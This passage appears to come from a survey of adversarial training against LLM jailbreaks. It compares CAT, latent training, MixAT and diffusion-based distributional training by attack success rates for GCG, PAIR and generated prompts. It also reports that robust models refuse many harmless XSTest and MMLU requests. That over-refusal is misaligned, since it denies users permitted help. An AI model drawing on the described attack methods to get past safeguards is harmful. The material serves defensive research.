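| Original | 63.8% | 8.9% | 19.7% | 48.8% |
| Refusal training without attacks | 63.9% | 14.3% | 3.9% | 13.5% |
| Embedding and latent attacks | 61.3% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 6.8% |

Plain refusal training accounts for most of the improvement in the last two columns, but not for the improvement against PAIR. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their automatic grader sometimes counted harmless replies as harmful, so the success rates may all be too high. In a comparison on Llama 2, their method needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours.

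Epsilon is even harder to interpret for hidden activations, since each unit can have its own range. Casper and colleagues tried rescaling the units and found no clear difference in the results. Sheshadri's group tried several limits and chose among them based on the results. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used a limit of 6.0 in its version of the method, which means little unless the reader knows the typical norm of the model's activations. Developers adjust epsilon in latent training until the model behaves well, whereas for images it defines how far the attacker may change the input.

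### Whether the ball covers real text

Zhu's group argued that an attacker who can alter embeddings is strictly stronger than one who can only change words. This is true if the changes have no size limit, but a small ball may contain no other words at all, and nearly every point in it is one that no text produces. Two embeddings of average length at right angles to each other are about 1.41 average lengths apart, 28 times the radius of 0.05 used for Llama 2. The ball is also centred on one request with a fixed number of tokens, so it cannot contain a longer rewording or a request with a GCG string at the end.

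CAT nevertheless protects against GCG, so some robustness carries over. Xhonneux's group reported a correlation of 0.99 between models' losses under embedding attacks and under GCG, but their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only four models, so the result is not conclusive.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offered a theoretical explanation. They studied a simplified transformer that learns linear rules from examples in its prompt and multiplies each input by an embedding matrix $W$. If an attacker changes an input by a vector $v$, the embedding changes by $Wv$, and

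$$\|Wv\|_2 \le \sigma_{\max} \|v\|_2 ,$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the matrix's largest singular value, the most by which it can stretch a vector. Withstanding every embedding change up to $\epsilon$ therefore covers every input change up to $\epsilon/\sigma_{\max}$. Fu and Wang proved a limit on the error under attack that falls as the training radius grows and that is lowest when the singular values are neither very large nor very small. They then added a penalty on the spread of the singular values to CAT, and report a better balance between robustness and usefulness on six models.

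The inputs in their proof, however, are continuous, and the attacker changes them by adding vectors. The theory explains why robustness passes through an embedding layer, but not why robustness to small changes in vectors should extend to whole new sentences.

Experiments suggest that it often does not. Dékány and colleagues attacked Llama 3 8B in seven ways, including plain requests, and counted a harmful request as successful if any of them worked. After CAT, 82.5% of requests succeeded, compared with 90% for the original model. Their method, MixAT, first rewords the request using a list of persuasion strategies and then perturbs the embeddings of the rewording. This moves the ball to a part of the space that CAT never reaches, and it lowered the success rate to 25%. As in image training, the attacks have to be recomputed as the model changes. When Dékány's group computed them all in advance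 on the original model, the success rate rose to 52.5%.

Even MixAT did poorly against a newer attack. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. The model takes a harmful reply and writes prompts that could plausibly have come before it. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on Llama 3 8B. The last column counts a request as a success if any of five attacks worked.

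| Training | GCG | PAIR | Diffusion-written prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39% | 30% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent | 9% | 15% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 77% | 77% |
| Distributional | 8% | 8% | 32% | 36% |

The last row shows Hu and colleagues' own method, which applies CAT to prompts written by the diffusion model. They set epsilon to infinity and limited only the number of attack steps. In their view, earlier methods searched thoroughly around each training prompt but had too few prompts to cover the many ways of asking for something. When they increased the number of generated prompts per request from 1 to 16, the success rate of diffusion-written prompts fell from 54% to 22%. Generated images had similarly improved robust image classifiers.

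The comparison favours their method because it trained on the kind of prompt that proved to be the strongest attack. Against GCG and PAIR, it did no better than MixAT. A new way of rewording requests might reveal weaknesses in it, as this one did in the other methods.

### Refusing harmless requests

Robust image classifiers lose accuracy on clean images, and the equivalent loss in robust chat models is mostly a tendency to refuse harmless requests. Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU often fail to detect this because they are usually run without chat formatting. Xhonneux's group used chat formatting to ask 5,700 MMLU questions. The original Zephyr model refused none, its CAT version refused 217 and the R2D2 model refused 308.

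Narrow training data explain part of the problem. Most of the harmful requests in the training set were commands, and the R2D2 model had learned to react to the wording. It refused a direct command to tell a story but answered a harmful request phrased as a polite question.

XSTest measures over-refusal with 250 harmless requests that overcautious models tend to refuse. Dékány's group tested Llama 3 8B on XSTest and on MT-Bench, which grades replies in conversation.

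| Training | MMLU | MT-Bench score | Harmless XSTest requests answered | Harmful requests that some attack got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8% | 73.3 | 98.0% | 90.0% |
| CAT | 58.0% | 65.7 | 48.4% | 82.5% |
| Latent, released model | 58.3% | 67.3 | 63.6% | 40.0% |
| MixAT | 59.1% | 55.6 | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| MixAT with GCG | 58.5% | 55.2 | 47.6% | 15.0% |

The adversarially trained models lost less than three points on MMLU. But the MixAT model refused more than half of the harmless requests, and its conversation score fell by almost 18 points. CAT had the worst balance between usefulness and robustness, because it refused nearly as many requests as MixAT but gave little protection against the strongest attack on each request. Larger models showed the same pattern. MixAT lowered the MMLU score of Qwen2.5-32B by only 0.4 points, but the share of XSTest requests the model answered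 fell from 98.8% to 47.2%.

The share of harmless requests a model answers depends heavily on which requests are used. Sheshadri's group had reported that their Llama 3 model answered 99.8% of harmless requests, but Dékány's group measured 63.6% on XSTest. Results from different groups are also hard to compare, since Hu's group scored the original Llama 3 at only 66.0% on XSTest.

Developers can adjust the balance between robustness and usefulness, much as they can with $\beta$ in TRADES. CAT and MixAT train a small set of added weights, and Dékány's group multiplied these by a constant after training. Larger constants made the model more robust but less useful, and constants above 1 made it refuse far too often. Hu's group varied their training settings instead. Some settings left the model almost as willing as the original to answer harmless requests, yet it resisted diffusion-written prompts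 about as well as models trained with earlier methods, which refused many more harmless requests. Some of those refusals were therefore probably avoidable, though this comparison again used the kind of prompt the model had trained on.
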